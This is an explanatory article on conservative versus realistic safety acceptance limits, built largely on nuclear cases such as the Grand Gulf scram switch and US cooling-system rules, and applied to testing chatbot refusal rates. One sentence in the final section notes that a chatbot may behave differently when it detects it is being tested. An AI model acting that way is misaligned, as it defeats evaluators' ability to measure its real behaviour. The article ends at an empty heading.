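# Conservative and realistic limits in safety acceptance criteria for AI systems

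## What an acceptance limit is and when it is called conservative or realistic

An acceptance limit is the value of a measured quantity at which a test result stops being acceptable. Engineers use such limits to decide whether a pump or a reactor may keep running, and the people who build and regulate AI systems face the same kind of decision. For example, they must decide how late a self-driving car can brake, or how many tumours a diagnostic program can miss, before the result is unacceptable.

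Acceptance limits are broadly either conservative or realistic. A conservative limit is based on worst-case assumptions, so that errors fall on the side its author thinks safe. A realistic limit is based on how a working system is expected to behave, with the uncertainty given separately. Nuclear engineers call the realistic kind "best estimate", and the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* includes both approaches as options. A single safety test involves several numbers, so it is important to specify which one is conservative or realistic.

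### A switch that shuts down a reactor

At the Grand Gulf nuclear plant in Mississippi, four pressure switches can trigger a scram, or emergency shutdown, if the pressure in the reactor climbs too high. Each switch consists of a transmitter, which turns pressure into an electric current, and a trip unit, which compares that current with a set value. Entergy, the plant's operator, calculated the setting in *Technical Specification Setpoint Determination for Reactor Dome Pressure Scram* (2013). The pressures below are in pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig) and, except for the top line, come from that calculation.

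| Pressure (psig) | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 1,325 | Safety limit (an illustrative figure) |
| 1,095 | The safety analysis assumes that the switch trips here |
| 1,079.7 | Highest trip value at which a tested switch still counts as working |
| 1,071.5 | Top of the band for a routine test |
| 1,064.7 | Setting of the switch |
| 1,057.9 | Bottom of the band for a routine test |
| 1,040 | Highest pressure in normal operation |

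The safety limit is the value beyond which nobody can rule out harm. Under US law (eCFR, *Technical specifications*), a reactor's safety limits protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material in. An operator who exceeds one must shut the reactor down and may restart it only when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees. The NRC uses 1,325 psig as an example when it explains these rules, so that figure may not be Grand Gulf's actual limit.

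The next value below the safety limit is the one used in the safety analysis, which calculates what would happen in an accident. For Grand Gulf, the analysts assumed that the main steam valves close and that the shutdown signals from both those valves and the neutron detectors fail. Only the pressure switch is then left to trigger the shutdown, and they assumed that it trips at 1,095 psig. This value has to be below the safety limit because pressure can keep rising for a moment after the trip.

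The setting is lower again, because nobody can know exactly where the switch will trip. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a public draft that was never adopted, distinguishes the setpoint, which a technician observes in a test, from the trip point, where the switch acts when the plant needs it. The two differ by an unknown error. Entergy estimated this error at 16 psi, based on the accuracy of the instruments, the temperature of the room, the quality of the test gauges and up to 30 months of drift between calibrations. A setting of 1,079 would therefore have been low enough, but the plant keeps its switch 14 psi lower.

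The test band concerns the health of the switch rather than the pressure in the reactor. At the end of a test, the technician must leave the switch within 3.90 psi of its target. If it has moved by more than 6.81 psi by the next test, someone needs to ask why.

### Neighbouring terms

An acceptance limit is a number, and the acceptance criterion is the full rule, which specifies what to measure, under what conditions, against which limit and with what confidence. (The IAEA glossary defines acceptance criteria more narrowly, as the bounds on an indicator of whether a component can do its job.) The conditions matter a good deal. In the Grand Gulf licence, the NRC distinguishes a calibration, which covers the whole channel including the sensor, from a functional test, in which the technician may inject a simulated signal as close to the sensor as practicable. The switch may therefore trip at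 1,064.7 in the functional test even though the sensor is faulty.

A margin is a distance between two values that engineers keep in reserve, such as the 30 psi between the setting and the 1,095 psi used in the safety analysis. It is easily confused with a tolerance, which is the deviation from a reference value that engineers expect and testers allow before someone must act.

The reference value is the result that testers measured when they knew the system was in good condition, and it can differ from the target. Suppose the target for the switch is 1,064.7 psig and a technician leaves it at 1,062, which is within the permitted 3.90 psi. Two years later, a colleague finds it at 1,069.5. The switch passes when measured from the target, because it is only 4.8 psi away, but it fails when measured from its reference value of 1,062, because it has moved 7.5 psi.

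A failure criterion defines the event or result that counts as a failure, and it usually lies further out than the tolerance. According to the NRC's (2004) standard specifications for this type of reactor, a device found away from its setting may still have been able to do its job, in which case resetting it is enough. Beyond some point, it could not have done its job. At Grand Gulf that point is 1,079.7 psig. The TSTF, an industry task force on plant specifications, says staff declare an instrument inoperable when a test finds it past this value. So a switch found at 1,074 psig needs an explanation, and one found at 1,081 psig has failed. By Entergy's figures, the failure point is 2.65 standard deviations from the setting, so a healthy switch should be found past it in about four of every thousand tests.

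A response-time limit is the longest time that a system or its human fallback may take to act and still pass the test. A switch can trip at the right pressure and still be too slow. For the shutdown system at Grand Gulf, response time is measured from when the pressure at the sensor passes the setting until the solenoids on the scram valves lose power. The licence also contains "completion times", which are different. They limit how long staff may take to complete a required action after they find a fault, such as four hours in one case concerning backup power.

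Degradation is a real worsening from the reference value, whether or not the result crosses a limit. An acceptance limit masks degradation when the result stays within the limit and so nobody acts on it.

### Missed faults and false alarms

Any limit can pass something broken, which is a missed fault, or flag something fine, which is a false alarm. Moving the limit makes one error less likely and the other more likely.

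The switch shows how steep the trade-off can be. Suppose a healthy switch moves between tests by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3.4 psi, which is half of Entergy's 6.81 psi because the company treats its uncertainties as two standard deviations. Suppose also that a hypothetical fault adds a shift of 10 psi. A normal distribution then gives the following results.

| Tolerance (psi) | False alarms per 1,000 healthy switches | Missed faults per 1,000 faulty switches |
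|---|---|---|
| ±3.4 | 317 | 26 |
| ±6.8 | 46 | 173 |
| ±10.2 | 3 | 523 |
| ±13.6 | fewer than 1 | 855 |

Entergy's actual band corresponds to the ±6.8 row, whose false-alarm rate is close to the 5% that the NRC draft recommends. Whether it is the best row depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common faults are. If one switch in a hundred has the fault, a round of 1,000 tests at ±6.8 will produce about 53 alarms, and only 8 of them will be real. A technician who has investigated the other 45 may well start taking alarms less seriously. Improving both columns at once requires a steadier instrument, a better gauge or repeated tests.

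Choosing the switch's setting involves the same trade-off, but for the reactor instead of the switch. If the setting is too high, the switch may trip too late. Here engineers often use a 95/95 bound, which covers at least 95% of cases with 95% confidence. An NRC staff member calculated the resulting risk of a late trip in a 2015 draft that the agency never issued, now among the NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*. If the setting is below the safety-analysis value by exactly the total uncertainty, 5% of errors fall outside the bound. When errors are symmetric, half of those make the switch trip early, which doesn't harm the barriers. The chance that measurement error carries the trip past the safety-analysis value is then at most 2.5%.

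A switch set too low will shut down a healthy reactor. Entergy checked for this too, and the result depends on whether the assumptions are worst-case or realistic. For its worst-case calculation, Entergy took the highest normal pressure, 1,040 psig, and added 5 psi for a passing swing and 30 psi for modelling error, giving a peak of 1,075. That is above the setting of 1,064.7, so such a swing would most likely trip the reactor. Entergy still recorded a pass, because its formula uses the size of the gap between the peak and the setting but ignores which is higher. Under the realistic assumption, which leaves out the 30 psi, the peak is 1,045, about three and a half standard deviations below the setting, so false trips should be very rare.

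### Conservative in which direction?

A conservative choice guards against a particular error. Someone guarding against a different error will choose the opposite, so "conservative" can mean either strict or lax, depending on the error.

A cautious designer assumes large errors, because a generous estimate of the uncertainty lowers the setting and makes the switch less likely to trip too late. But a generous estimate would also widen the band of passing test results and let a broken switch through, so a cautious tester allows only small errors.

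Entergy's calculation has a different figure for each purpose. To place the setting, it combined the instrument error (4.94 psi) and the gauge error (6.49 psi) as independent random quantities, and then added the whole of the drift (7.85 psi) on top, as though the drift always pushed the same way as everything else:

√(4.94² + 6.49²) + 7.85 = 16.0 psi

For the false-trip check it treated drift as one more independent error, which is the more realistic view, since independent errors partly cancel:

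√(4.94² + 6.49² + 7.85²) = 11.3 psi

For the test band it counted only the movement that a technician should expect to see on the day, and arrived at 6.8 psi.

Swapping these figures would cause problems either way. If the test tolerance were 16 psi, a switch could drift by 15 psi, more than four standard deviations of its normal movement, without anyone having to examine it. If the designer allowed only 6.8 psi for error, the setting could be 1,088 psig and the switch might trip too late. The realistic figure is therefore the stricter one in the test. Anyone who calls a limit conservative should also say which error it is meant to prevent.

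### The same terms for an AI model

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on a fixed set of 1,000 harmful requests, and the model refused 985 of them at release, after thorough checks. The reference value is 98.5%. The developer might set the acceptance limit at 95% and the tolerance at one percentage point, so that any larger fall from the reference value leads to an investigation. The failure criterion must define a failed refusal, including whether a warning followed by usable instructions counts as one. The acceptance criterion includes all of this, along with the model version, the filters around it and the number of attempts at each request. A later version that refuses 960 requests would meet the 95% limit, even though it answers 40 harmful requests instead of 15. This fall of 2.5 percentage points would be investigated only because it exceeds the tolerance.

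It is easy to confuse a false alarm by the model, which refuses a harmless question, with a false alarm by the test, which fails a model that has not become worse. People often call a model conservative because it refuses a lot, meaning that it guards against harmful answers. But refusing can also be unsafe, for example when a nurse needs to know a maximum dose.

The comparison with a pressure switch holds up reasonably well as far as the vocabulary goes. It strains in three places.

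A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request now and answer the same request a minute later. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting an answer, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A refusal rate of 99% therefore means little until the developer specifies how many attempts it covers. The measured rate also varies between test runs, even if the model stays the same. With a true rate of 98.5% and 1,000 independent requests, the results have a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, so a tolerance much below 0.8 points would mostly flag random variation.

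Models also change often. Entergy could estimate a transmitter's drift from a statistical analysis of the same type of transmitter, and it calibrates the transmitter every two years, but an AI developer may replace the model, its instructions or its filters within weeks. The new version is more like a different instrument than one that has drifted, so someone has to show that the old reference value still applies.

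The hardest difference is at the top of the chain, where AI has no agreed safety limit. Engineers can study a vessel's steel to find the pressure at which it gives way, but no refusal rate marks the start of harm. One answered request may come to nothing, or it may supply the missing step to somebody who already has a laboratory, and the refusal rate is the same in both cases. A developer therefore cannot work down from a safety limit, as the designers of the switch did, and has to base the acceptance limit on something else, perhaps a judgement about likely misuse or what the current model already achieves. A limit based on what the current model achieves is realistic in the engineer's sense, but it has no known connection to any level of harm.

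## Worst-case analysis and best-estimate analysis

Entergy could test its pressure switch, but engineers can't break a reactor's largest pipe to see what would happen, so they calculate the result and compare it with a limit. A worst-case analysis uses pessimistic inputs and produces one number, which should be worse than anything that would really happen. A best-estimate analysis uses realistic inputs and produces a range of plausible results. Engineers and regulators have argued over these two methods for half a century, mostly about the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the water that cools the fuel escapes.

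### The US rule for a broken pipe

In most reactors, the uranium sits in long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy called cladding. The fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown because its radioactive products continue to decay. If a large pipe breaks, the water rushes out (the "blowdown") and the tubes heat up until emergency pumps refill the vessel and cover the fuel again (the "reflood"). Meanwhile, the hot zirconium reacts with steam to form a brittle oxide. Tubes that become too brittle may shatter when cold water reaches them, and the fuel could then collapse into a heap that is hard to cool.

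The US rule for this accident is section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.46). The text in force in July 2026, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, sets five criteria. The cladding must not get hotter than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), and oxidation must not consume more than 17% of its thickness at any point. The reaction with steam may produce at most 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last as long as the decay heat does. An operator must show that the reactor would meet these criteria for pipe breaks of many sizes, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with water flowing from both ends.

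The three numerical limits apply to calculated values, so the strictness of the rule depends as much on the calculation method as on the limits.

### Why 2,200 °F?

The temperature limit came out of a 1973 hearing at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor. In *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, Hache and Chung (2001) examined the records to find the reasons for the limit.

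The main evidence was an experiment by D. O. Hobson of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Hobson heated tubes in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into short rings and squeezed the rings to see whether they would bend or break. For tubes heated to 2,200 °F or less, the result depended on how much sound metal remained between the brittle outer layers. At 2,400 °F this relationship no longer held. Six samples spent only two minutes at that temperature, and more than 65% of the wall was still metal that should have been ductile, yet all six broke without bending.

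The cause was oxygen dissolved in the remaining metal. The metal becomes brittle near room temperature once it contains more than about 0.7% oxygen by weight, and it can absorb that much at 2,400 °F but not at 2,200 °F. A limit on oxidation alone would not have prevented this embrittlement, so the AEC also limited temperature.

Other experimenters had plunged hot tubes into water, and the tubes with less than 17% oxidation survived. The commissioners found these results reassuring but did not want to rely on them, because that would have meant claiming to know in detail what happens inside a core during the accident. They preferred to require cladding that could still bend, whatever forces it might meet. They also considered that the heat-producing reaction between zirconium and steam might accelerate out of control, but this was a secondary concern. Hache and Chung think that on its own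 it would have led to a somewhat higher limit.

The 2,200 °F figure is therefore roughly the top of the range in which the experimenters could predict when cladding turns brittle. The commissioners called it conservative but added that the data would not support a less conservative choice.

The AEC's staff based the 17% limit on the ring tests, from which they first derived a threshold for the thickness of the brittle layers. They then replaced this threshold with a percentage of oxidation, which they calculated with the Baker-Just equation, a 1962 formula for the speed of the reaction between zirconium and steam. According to Hache and Chung, a more realistic formula would have given a limit below 17%.

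An analyst therefore can't simply substitute a better formula and keep the old limit. Suppose, for illustration, that Baker-Just overstates oxidation by 30%. A ring that broke at a calculated 17% had actually oxidised by about 13%. An analyst who calculates 15% with an accurate formula and applies the old 17% limit will pass cladding that would break. In this example, the more realistic calculation makes the criterion less safe because the limit contained a correction for the old formula's error. However, later experimenters who measured the layers directly also found that tubes stayed ductile below 17%, as long as the metal contained little hydrogen.

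The 1973 hearing seems to have missed the effect of hydrogen on cladding. Cladding with more than about 700 parts per million of hydrogen can be brittle even when its oxidation is below 17%, and some types of fuel absorb that much during long use. Frepoli, Yurko and colleagues (2016) wrote that NRC-sponsored experiments suggested the criteria were not conservative for such fuel. The NRC had already proposed replacing the criteria in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), but both limits were still in the rule in July 2026.

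### Pessimism by regulation

The AEC prescribed the method of calculation along with the limits. The method is in eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, and until 1988 operators had no alternative. An NRC document puts the number of required and acceptable features at about 40, including these:

| Part of the calculation | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|
| Reactor power | At least 1.02 times the licensed power, to allow for instrument error |
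| Decay heat | 1.2 times the values in a draft standard of 1971, as if the reactor had been running forever |
| Reaction of cladding with steam | The Baker-Just equation, with an unlimited supply of steam |
| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has happened |
| Emergency water during the early "bypass" period (for some breaks in pressurized-water reactors) | All of it is lost |
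| Boiling | Once efficient boiling has stopped at a point on a fuel rod, it does not return there during the blowdown |
| Slow reflood (less than one inch per second, in pressurized-water reactors) | Only steam cools the fuel |

Some of these are ordinary allowances for error. The 2% added to power covers error in the instruments that measure it, and NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) lets operators use a smaller allowance if they justify it. Others override the calculated physics, such as the rule that the analyst must keep efficient boiling switched off even where the program's results for temperature and flow would justify its return.

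Appendix K allows some realistic models alongside the pessimistic ones. For example, an analyst may calculate friction in the pipes with a model that agrees with experiments.

### The change in 1988

By the 1980s, researchers had learned much more about these accidents, and the NRC concluded that actual cladding temperatures would be much lower than those calculated under Appendix K. In the Federal Register (1988), it announced a second way of complying. An operator may use a realistic model if it has compared the model with experimental data and estimated the uncertainty. It must then show a "high level of probability" that the result will stay within the limits. The NRC considered the 95th percentile adequate for this. The limits did not change, and operators may still use Appendix K.

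For a hypothetical plant, Appendix K gives a peak of 2,150 °F. A realistic calculation might give 1,600 °F, with 95% of the plausible results below 1,900 °F. The operator compares the 1,900 °F, not the 1,600 °F, with the limit of 2,200 °F. The margin is now 300 °F instead of 50 °F, although nothing at the plant has changed.

The NRC expected some operators to use the extra margin to raise their plants' power, and its staff judged that the added risk from a 5% increase was negligible. One critic objected that the agency only wanted to save money and that large conservatisms were fine. The NRC replied that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as the uncertainty does. It also argued that unnecessary margin uses up resources that could improve safety elsewhere, but admitted that this benefit was hard to quantify.

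That admission weakens the NRC's case somewhat, since it had a figure for the reduction in operators' power levels but none for the gain in safety. The critic's case is not very strong either, because according to the NRC's analysis, large breaks are so improbable that the choice of method has little effect on the risk to the public.

The argument continued in July 2026, when the NRC proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism".

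### The IAEA's four options

An analysis can be pessimistic in some parts and realistic in others. The IAEA's guide on deterministic safety analysis describes four options, which differ in which parts they treat pessimistically.

| Option | Computer model | Which safety equipment works | Starting conditions, such as power and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
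| Combined | Realistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| Best estimate plus uncertainty | Realistic | Pessimistic | Realistic, with uncertainty |
| Risk-informed | Realistic | Based on the probability of failure | Realistic, with uncertainty |

A calculation under Appendix K is close to the conservative option, and the 1988 alternative corresponds to best estimate plus uncertainty (BEPU). A BEPU analyst treats the physics and the state of the plant at the start of the accident realistically, but still usually assumes that an important piece of emergency equipment has failed.

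The risk-informed option replaces this last assumption with probabilities, which does not always make the analysis more lenient. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. Under the usual assumption of a single failure, the analyst takes one pump away and checks that the other is enough. That is pessimistic in the 98% of cases when both pumps would start, but optimistic in the one case in 10,000 when neither would. Failure of both pumps is more likely if a flood or a power cut could disable them together. A risk-informed analyst has to consider these cases and estimate how likely they are.

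The NRC has moved in this direction. In 2005 it proposed a rule that would treat pipe breaks differently above and below a certain size, which it chose partly from estimates of how often breaks occur. Probabilistic risk assessment is central to Part 53, the NRC's new voluntary licensing framework for reactors, whereas it mostly plays a supporting role in the older rules (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*).

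### What pessimism is good for

The best argument for a worst-case analysis is that its margin can cover mistakes nobody has found yet. Appendix K originally allowed analysts to use the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a formula for how well a film of steam carries heat away from the fuel. Researchers later found that it overestimates the cooling under some conditions, which is an error on the dangerous side. The NRC stopped listing the formula as acceptable but let operators who already used it continue, because their calculations were pessimistic enough in other respects to remain conservative overall. A best-estimate analysis has much less margin for undiscovered mistakes, because its uncertainty range covers only the errors the analyst thought of.

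A worst-case analysis is also easier to check. An inspector can compare the operator's inputs with Appendix K and see whether the decay heat includes the factor of 1.2. To check a best-estimate analysis, the inspector must judge whether each input has a sensible range and whether the program describes the accident properly. The NRC developed its own method of estimating uncertainty to audit best-estimate analyses. Outside reviewers generally favoured the method in 1988, but some doubted whether the agency could demonstrate it for every phase of an accident.

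Prescribed inputs also leave less room for manipulation. An analyst whose 95th percentile comes out at 2,230 °F can get below the limit by arguing that one input varies a little less than previously thought. This can happen without dishonesty, because analysts tend to look harder at results they don't like. The NRC's reporting rules guard against a related problem. An operator must report within 30 days if errors and changes in its model add up to more than 50 °F, regardless of their direction, so two errors of 40 °F in opposite directions count as 80 °F.

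The conservative assumptions in Appendix K may well have left enough margin to cover cladding weakened by hydrogen too. But the people who chose the factor of 1.2 for decay heat had not considered hydrogen, so engineers needed new experiments to find out whether the margin was sufficient.

### How pessimistic inputs add up

A worst-case analysis that combines several pessimistic inputs can describe a very unlikely case. Suppose an analyst sets each input at its 95th percentile, the value it exceeds only 5% of the time. If the inputs are independent, the chance that two are both at least that bad is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. For three inputs it is 1 in 8,000, and for five it is 1 in 3.2 million.

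These figures greatly understate the probability of such a bad result, because a result can be just as bad when one input is extreme and the others are moderate. The probability has to be calculated from the combined distribution. For example, a radiation dose may be the product of *n* independent factors, such as the amount of material and the fraction that escapes, each with a log-normal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and a 95th percentile of ten times its median. An analyst who sets every factor to its 95th percentile gets a dose of 10ⁿ times the median. The true 95th percentile of the dose is only 10^√*n* times the median, because the logarithms of the factors add, and the spread of a sum of independent quantities grows with the square root of their number.

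| Inputs at their 95th percentile | Stacked result (multiples of the median dose) | True 95th percentile (multiples of the median dose) | Chance of exceeding the stacked result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | about 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 172 | about 1 in 8,500 |

An analyst with five inputs who wanted a result that is safe 95% of the time would overshoot by a factor of almost 600, even though each step looks reasonable on its own.

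All of this assumes the inputs are independent. If one cause drives them all, they reach their bad values together, and in the extreme case the stacked result is the 95th percentile. A hot summer, for example, might warm the cooling water and weaken the backup generators in the same week. This is a good argument for stacking, but anyone who makes it should be able to name the common cause.

### Misleading accidents and unknown margins

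Stacking pessimistic assumptions can also distort the calculated course of an accident. The IAEA's guide gives the example of a small leak, where the seemingly pessimistic assumption of high reactor power may make the calculated peak fuel temperature too low. Higher power produces more steam bubbles, which raise the level of the frothing water around the fuel and keep the fuel covered for longer in the calculation. An analyst can't always tell in advance which assumption is pessimistic.

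Even when the calculated peak temperature errs on the safe side, the timing may be wrong. An Appendix K calculation may keep a spot on a fuel rod hot until the reflood when in reality it would have cooled earlier. Emergency procedures based on that calculation would prepare operators for an accident that unfolds differently from a real one. The NRC similarly warned in the Federal Register that its existing methods could lead to poorer procedures and cooling systems. The official action plan written after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had already called for more realistic models of small breaks, which are much more likely than large ones.

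A worst-case analysis also leaves the true margin unknown. In the hypothetical plant above, the Appendix K result was 50 °F below the limit, but this does not show how far below the limit an actual accident would stay. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators, describes one operator that routinely calculated both a worst-case dose and a best estimate. For doses inside the body, the two differed by a factor of about 200. When the operator examined the best estimate, it found so many pessimistic assumptions that it judged even this figure suitably conservative.

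The opposite mistake is to use the same margin several times. The guide describes cases in which staff respond to one unexpected problem after another by pointing to the same conservative assumption. Each response may be correct by itself, but together the problems can use up the whole margin.

### When caution makes a plant less safe

The Safety Case Forum goes further and calls over-conservatism a potential enemy of safety, mainly because safety measures have risks of their own. If analysts exaggerate the danger of an accident, the plant may need more inspections and maintenance, and the workers who carry out this unnecessary work are exposed to radiation. Excessive requirements can also delay the dismantling of an old facility, so the hazard remains for longer.

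In one of its cases, designers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, based on the hottest liquid it might hold. In practice the tank became too cold, so the staff took two of the coils out of service. A disused coil could have leaked and filled with radioactive liquid, which would have flowed out past the shielding when somebody reopened the coil. A later safety review caught this before it happened. At another site, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, and the operator installed an interlock to keep the door shut whenever fuel was there. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the interlock. Incidents like this can make workers take the next safety requirement less seriously.

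The guide also warns against too little conservatism. One analyst knew of two fires at a facility in ten years, argued that the causes had been dealt with, and put the future rate at one fire in 10,000 years. Caution matters most near a "cliff edge", where a slightly worse input leads to a different kind of accident. For instance, a liquid that is a little more radioactive than expected might start to heat itself, and an analyst who used the average radioactivity would miss this.

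The guide advises making the overall result conservative instead of every input. Typically, an analyst would set two inputs at about their 95th percentile and the rest at their mean. In the three-factor example above, this gives a dose of about 270 times the median, which the true dose would exceed about 1% of the time. That is still cautious, but far below the 1,000 times the median that results from using pessimistic values for all three factors. The guide also recommends listing every pessimistic and optimistic assumption, and running a best-estimate calculation alongside the conservative one to see how far apart the results are.

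This guidance comes from representatives of nuclear operators, who pay for extra safety measures, and it is neither mandatory nor a regulator's standard. The cases are anonymous, and the guide includes no count of how often excessive caution has caused harm compared with how often it has prevented harm. But the arithmetic of stacking is correct regardless of who presents it, and the cooling coils are a plausible example of how a precaution can create a new fault.

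### What a best estimate requires

A best estimate is only as good as the model behind it. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, expresses the problem in one equation:

Y_true = M(X, C) + D(X)

Here Y_true is the real value of a quantity such as peak cladding temperature. M is the computer model, X is the set of inputs, such as reactor power, and C is the set of constants that engineers adjust to make the model fit their data. D is the discrepancy, which is how far off the model is even when its inputs are correct.

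Engineers can explore the first term by running the model many times with different inputs, and a standard formula gives the number of runs needed for a 95/95 bound. But more runs give them no information about D. To estimate D, they have to validate the model by comparing its results with measurements. Nuclear engineers have spent decades doing this with tests on heated rods, in small vessels and in a few large facilities, and they still have to extrapolate to a full-sized reactor. When the NRC changed its rule in 1988, it was still waiting for most of the full-scale tests of one important effect, the loss of emergency water through the break.

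AI developers can do part of this. For the chatbot that refused 985 of 1,000 harmful requests, the refusal rate has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points, which describes how much the rate would vary with other requests of the same kind. The discrepancy is the difference between the test and actual use, where people write in other languages, spread a request over a long conversation or connect the chatbot to other software. The chatbot may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, a problem that reactor engineers don't have.

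How well a developer can estimate this discrepancy depends on the application. An engineer can simulate an emergency stop by a self-driving car, repeat it on a test track and compare the braking distances. A hospital can compare a program's reading of a scan with the biopsy that follows. A chatbot's developer could predict the refusal rate in ordinary use and check it against a sample of real conversations. The discrepancy is much harder to estimate for severe misuse, because such misuse is rare and those responsible try to hide it. There seems to be no validated model for deriving the probability of harm from such misuse from a test score, so a developer cannot give a best estimate in the nuclear sense.

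Using worst-case tests instead does not fully solve the problem. A tester can create harsh conditions by switching off the chatbot's filters and allowing 100 attempts at each request. But the NRC could call Appendix K conservative with confidence because it had compared the Appendix K results with those of its best-estimate programs. Without a similar comparison, the tester does not know how much harsher the test is than actual use, or whether a determined group with more time and better tools would produce even worse results.

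## Tolerance thresholds and how wide to set them

The two test bands for the Grand Gulf switch have standard names. The 6.81 psi that the switch may move between tests is its as-found tolerance, and the technician checks the switch against it before adjusting anything. The 3.90 psi allowed at the end of the test is its as-left tolerance.

The as-found tolerance detects faults, while the as-left tolerance keeps small movements from adding up. Suppose a switch's setpoint drifts up by 6 psi between tests and the technician compares each reading only with the previous one. The switch passes every time, but if nobody resets it, the setpoint will be 60 psi too high after ten tests. AI developers face the same problem when they repeatedly replace a model.

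### From a one-sided limit to a two-sided band

US plants used to judge a switch mainly by its "allowable value", the reading past which they declared it inoperable. At Grand Gulf, that value is the failure point of 1,079.7 psig. The NRC notes that many older plants set their allowable values without a consistent analysis of how the instruments should perform.

A broken switch can still pass a check against a well-calculated allowable value. The value limits movement in one direction only, so a switch whose setting falls from 1,064.7 to 1,045 psig passes, although it has moved almost 20 psi and something is probably wrong with it. Extra margin makes such faults harder to detect. NRC staff pointed out in comments in a TSTF draft that when a plant sets its switch more cautiously than necessary, an abnormally large movement may still not reach the allowable value. Operators might then conclude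 that the instrument works, even though it no longer behaves as the calculations predict.

The NRC raised its concern in 2002 while reviewing one plant's request to change its licence. The industry did not share this concern, and the TSTF called its own proposal a compromise. In 2006 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, asked the agency to delay publishing its position and warned of effects on plant operations. The NRC (2006) refused because the two sides had already held numerous public meetings. It also said that the issue required no immediate safety action and that the published position would not oblige plants to do anything.

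That document, Regulatory Issue Summary 2006-17, made the two-sided as-found tolerance the benchmark for judging an instrument. If a switch's setting has drifted too far in either direction, staff must evaluate the switch before returning it to service. The NRC kept this position in Regulatory Guide 1.105, its guide to instrument settings, last revised in 2021.

GE-Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *GEH Methodology for Implementing TSTF-493 Revision 4* (2011) sets out four possible results of a test. With Grand Gulf's figures they look like this:

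| Switch found at (psig) | Result | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,066 | Within the as-left tolerance | Record the reading |
| 1,070 | Outside the as-left tolerance, within the as-found tolerance | Reset the switch |
| 1,074 or 1,050 | Outside the as-found tolerance, on the safe side of the allowable value | Treat the switch as degraded, reset it, and return it to service only if it works properly and should pass the next test |
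| 1,081 | Past the allowable value | Declare the switch inoperable until they have reset and evaluated it |

The reading of 1,050 psig poses no danger to the reactor vessel, because the switch would trip early. It still needs an explanation, since whatever lowered the trip point by 15 psi could raise it next time.

### Small for the test, large for the setting

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.105 endorses a 2018 standard by the International Society of Automation, ISA 67.04.01, and quotes a footnote from it that gives "conservative" two opposite meanings. A conservative test tolerance is "on the smaller side, so as not to mask any adverse performance", while a conservative estimate of the total uncertainty is on the larger side, so that the designer leaves enough room between the setting and the value in the safety analysis.

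Entergy followed the same principle, using 16.0 psi for the setting and 6.8 psi for the test band. The same quantity may need opposite treatment in the two calculations. In a 2020 draft of the guide, the NRC advised plants to estimate drift low for the test and high for the setting.

How drift builds up is uncertain. In an NRC example, a transmitter's maker specifies a drift of 0.25% every six months, and the plant calibrates the transmitter every 24 months. If the transmitter always drifts the same way, the total is four times 0.25%, or 1.0%. If each six-month drift is random and independent of the others, some of the movement cancels and the total is √4 times 0.25%, or 0.5%. An engineer who doesn't know which is right could follow the draft's advice by allowing 1.0% when choosing the setting and 0.5% when choosing the test tolerance.

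### Calculating the band

One accepted way of calculating the as-found tolerance is to take the square root of the sum of the squares:

T = √(A² + D² + M²)

A is the accuracy of the instrument, D is the drift expected between tests and M is the error of the test equipment. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, as Entergy's false-trip check does. Engineers also have to state each error at the same level, usually two standard deviations. A healthy instrument then stays inside the band in about 95% of tests.

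Suppose the accuracy is 0.5% of the instrument's span (the range it can measure), the drift is 1.0% and the test equipment error is 0.5%:

T = √(0.5² + 1.0² + 0.5²) = √1.5 ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose that somebody adds 3% for the heat and radiation of an accident:

T = √(0.5² + 1.0² + 0.5² + 3.0²) = √10.5 ≈ 3.2%

The 3% allowance belongs in the calculation of the setting because the instrument may have to work during an accident. But there is no accident during a routine test, so including the allowance there only widens the tolerance. If the instrument has drifted by 3.0%, three times the expected amount, a test with the correct tolerance of 1.2% will almost certainly catch it. With the wider tolerance, the instrument will pass about three tests in four.

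Squaring also gives the largest term most of the influence. Leaving out the test equipment would narrow the correct band only from 1.2% to 1.1%, whereas including the accident allowance makes it more than two and a half times as wide. A reviewer should therefore look first at the largest term under the square root.

According to GE-Hitachi Nuclear Energy, a plant may include other effects in the formula, such as temperature changes between calibrations, if it can justify them and the resulting tolerance is still small enough to detect abnormal performance. In its abandoned 2014 draft, the NRC added that a plant which makes an instrument more accurate should also tighten the test tolerance, or explain why it hasn't. With the old tolerance, the test would miss faults that the better instrument could reveal.

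### When a result falls outside the band

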